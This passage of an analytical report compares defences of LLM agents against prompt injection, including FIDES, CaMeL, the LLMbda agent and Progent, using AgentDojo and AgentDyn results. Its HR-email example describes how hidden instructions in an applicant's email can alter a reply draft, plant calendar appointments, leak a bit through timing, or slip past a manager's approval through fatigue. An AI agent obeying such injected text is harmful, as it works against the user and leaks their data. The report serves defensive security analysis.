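security cases. For each task, a short program inspects the agent's answer and the changes in the simulated world, and decides whether the agent succeeded. A similar program decides whether the attacker did. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The benchmark reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

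A monitor that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of 0% and a utility close to 0%. The utility might not be exactly 0%, because an agent can pass a few tasks by doing nothing. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which presents FIDES, reports such tasks, as well as others that an agent passed by guessing. One of these asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions from the planner, but the planner treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

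### Utility with and without policy checks

Only the banking tasks have figures for all three of FIDES, CaMeL and the LLMbda agent, each tested with its model and with policy checks in force. Costa and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows of the table in 2025, and Garby and colleagues ran the rest in 2026. All the figures measure benign utility.

| System | Model | Checks off | Checks on |
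|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | (always on) | 75.0% |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | (always on) | 64.6% |
| LLMbda agent without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | (always on) | 54.2% |

CaMeL completed just over half as many tasks with the checks on as with them off. It completed 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models, which suggests that the policy, rather than the model's ability, set the limit. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, which enforces similar policies through the programming language Haskell, also completed fewer of the 21 Slack tasks with policies (8) than without them (15), and that CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

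CaMeL's designers reported a much better figure in 2025. According to Narisetty and colleagues, they found that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The 77% covers more than banking, where unusually many tasks require the agent to act on what it reads. Costa and colleagues count 7 such tasks among the 16 in banking, but only 2 among the 40 office tasks.

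With GPT-4o and policy checks on, FIDES averaged 50% across all four settings. An ordinary agent averaged 42% with the same checks and 84% without them. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest compared with unprotected systems. That description fits their result with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, where FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent when neither had policy checks, but it doesn't fit the fall from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o.

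Part of that fall came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing the names of hidden variables. With checks on, replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

Comparisons are most reliable within one study. GPT-4o, the best model in the original AgentDojo tests in 2024, solved less than 66% of the tasks, but a year later Costa and colleagues' ordinary agent solved about 82% of them with GPT-4o. Differences in prompts or model versions may explain the gap. Results also depend on how data is labeled. Costa and colleagues labeled a type of data untrusted if any AgentDojo attack uses it, so every email body was untrusted, even one from a coworker. A company that can verify its senders could use less cautious labels, and its assistant could then complete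 more tasks.

The comparison between CaMeL and the LLMbda agent uses the same tasks and models, but the LLMbda agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its program endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, its lead over CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5 shrinks from 27 percentage points to 17. The comparison has only 16 tasks, so the 95% margins of error are also wide, from ±19 to ±27 points.

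### Replying to an email

Suppose an HR manager asks the staff assistant to read an email from Lena, a job applicant, and reply to her question about the start date. If the company uses a fence, the monitor withdraws the email tool as soon as the assistant reads Lena's untrusted message, so the assistant can't send a reply even if her message is harmless. Dongol acknowledges this drawback of fences.

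The company could instead set the recipient beforehand, as in the plan to email Ben a summary of a CV. Hidden instructions in Lena's email could then change what the reply says, but not who receives it or whether the assistant sends it.

The tool stays available, so the fence theorem no longer applies and the company has to rely on a theorem about labels. The monitor must also check that the draft contains nothing secret, since Lena herself may be the attacker. If the answer draws on the manager's private calendar, the monitor blocks it.

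The secrecy theorem in FIDES doesn't cover what Lena could infer from the agent's choice of actions, such as whether it replied at all. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property, called explicit secrecy, because noninterference would be too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had read a secret could in effect no longer use any tool whose effects an outsider can see.

The recipient is harder to fix in advance if the email determines what to do. Suppose the manager says, "If Lena asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." Costa and colleagues ask the quarantined model whether the email requests a meeting and accept only yes or no. The planner sees only that answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model pass the details straight to the calendar tool. An attacker can still cause an unwanted appointment and write its details.

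Alternatively, the manager can approve the exact message, so that an injected call can send only that reply. Dongol shows that a small leak remains if the attacker can time the emails. Suppose hidden instructions tell the assistant to send a private note. If the note differs from the approved reply, the monitor refuses the call and the reply goes out at the planned step. If they are identical, the monitor allows the injected call and the reply arrives one step early. The attacker learns whether the note matches the reply, which reveals little about a long note but more if both might be a single word. The proof also assumes the manager's approval can be trusted, so it doesn't help if she approves a draft that an injection has altered.

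With explicit endorsement, a monitor that requires trusted text lets the draft through without anyone's approval. Secrets remain protected, but an attacker can control the draft's content unless the program endorses only a choice from a fixed list. With eight standard replies, Lena's email can influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of the answer. Garby and colleagues present endorsement as a programmable form of user confirmation, but a manager sees a message before approving it, while the model that writes the program decides to endorse the draft before it exists.

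Fixing the recipient is probably the best choice for Lena's question, because the manager has already named her and the answer requires no private information. Human approval makes more sense when the reply must include private information, since only a person can judge whether she should have it.

### The cost of asking people

Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation tire users and give attackers opportunities to manipulate them. Narisetty and colleagues make the same criticism of CaMeL and a similar system, RTBAS, which both ask the user to confirm an action when it has to depend on untrusted text. Neither paper bases this warning on its own experiments, so neither reports how often people approve harmful actions.

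Even a low rate would matter, because it turns an exact guarantee into a probability. Suppose the manager overlooks one altered draft in twenty, and her lapses are independent. An attacker who gets 20 altered drafts in front of her has a chance of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

that she approves at least one. She might become suspicious after the first few, which would lower the chance. But if she approves dozens of harmless emails every day, she might also read each one less carefully. The company could reserve approval for messages that contain private data or go to new addresses, and let fixed plans handle the rest.

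### Plans fixed in advance and open-ended tasks

The best evidence that fixed plans are enough comes from Costa and colleagues, who sorted all 97 AgentDojo tasks by hand. By their percentages, 26 tasks need only a fixed chain of tool calls, such as forwarding three emails. Another 51 need a model to read the data, for example to summarise it, but the next step doesn't depend on what the model finds. It does in the remaining 20. So 77 tasks, or 79%, fit a plan the assistant could write before reading anything untrusted.

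In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count even fewer open-ended tasks in AgentDojo, only 6 of 97, but they consider this a flaw in the benchmark. If nearly every task follows a predictable course, a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. They also object that AgentDojo's documents contain few helpful instructions, whereas a real checkout page may tell the agent to log in first. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction it finds would prevent the purchase.

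Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. They report that defences which rely heavily on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their utility on these tasks. They conclude that nearly all the defences they tested are far from ready for real use.

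The drop confirms that a system built around fixed plans struggles with tasks chosen because they don't fit a fixed plan. It doesn't measure how common such tasks are, because Li and colleagues included no others. AgentDojo's 79% has the same weakness, since its designers wrote the tasks themselves instead of sampling them from people's actual work.

Ma and colleagues argue that people typically leave details for the agent to work out, which supports the sceptics. This seems plausible, and an agent that needs every step spelled out saves little effort. But a user can leave out details without letting strangers fill them in. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to complete the tasks on her to-do list. The assistant can't plan its actions before reading the list, but if only Ana can write to it, the list is as trustworthy as her request, and the monitor can let the plan depend on it. The problem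 comes when colleagues or outsiders can add items. A company could therefore make some open-ended tasks safe by controlling who can write to the sources they rely on.

### From research systems to products

Companies can already buy monitors that check tool calls against rules, including AWS's AgentCore and NVIDIA's OpenShell. Designs that separate the planner from untrusted data require more changes. In their comparison of defences, Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner. Progent can be placed in front of an existing agent without changing it, but its guarantee is weaker than those of CaMeL and FIDES because it checks only the names and arguments of tool calls, not where the data came from.

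The extra computation is another obstacle. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In their own tests of Progent with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls as undefended ones. Utility under attack fell from 45% to 27% on average. It didn't change on the banking tasks, but fell by more than half on the Slack tasks.

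These drawbacks are a reason to expect slow adoption, but they don't measure it. A product on sale may have few users, and many of them may have switched on only the simplest rules. Li and colleagues based their verdict that the defences aren't ready on benchmark scores, not a survey of companies. A useful survey would ask whether the monitor covers every tool, whether it tracks untrusted data, and how often staff override it.

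### A test on real requests

To measure how much work a restricted assistant can do, a company could draw 1,000 requests at random from its assistant's logs and run each one twice with the same model, once with policy checks on and once with them off. It would have to set the policy and labels beforehand so that nobody could adjust them to fit the sample. Testers would record whether the restricted assistant completed each request alone, completed it after an approval, or failed, and whether the policy or the model caused each failure. With 1,000 requests, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

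The test should also include attackers who know the policy, and it should mix a few altered drafts into the approval requests to measure how often staff miss them. Logs underrepresent tasks the assistant can't do, because people stop asking for them. The company could correct for this by giving some staff an unrestricted assistant in a simulated office and recording what they ask it to do.

The supporters would be right about that company if the restricted assistant completed most requests alone, including the ones staff value most. The sceptics would be right if it handled only routine requests, or if staff had to approve so many actions that they stopped reading them.
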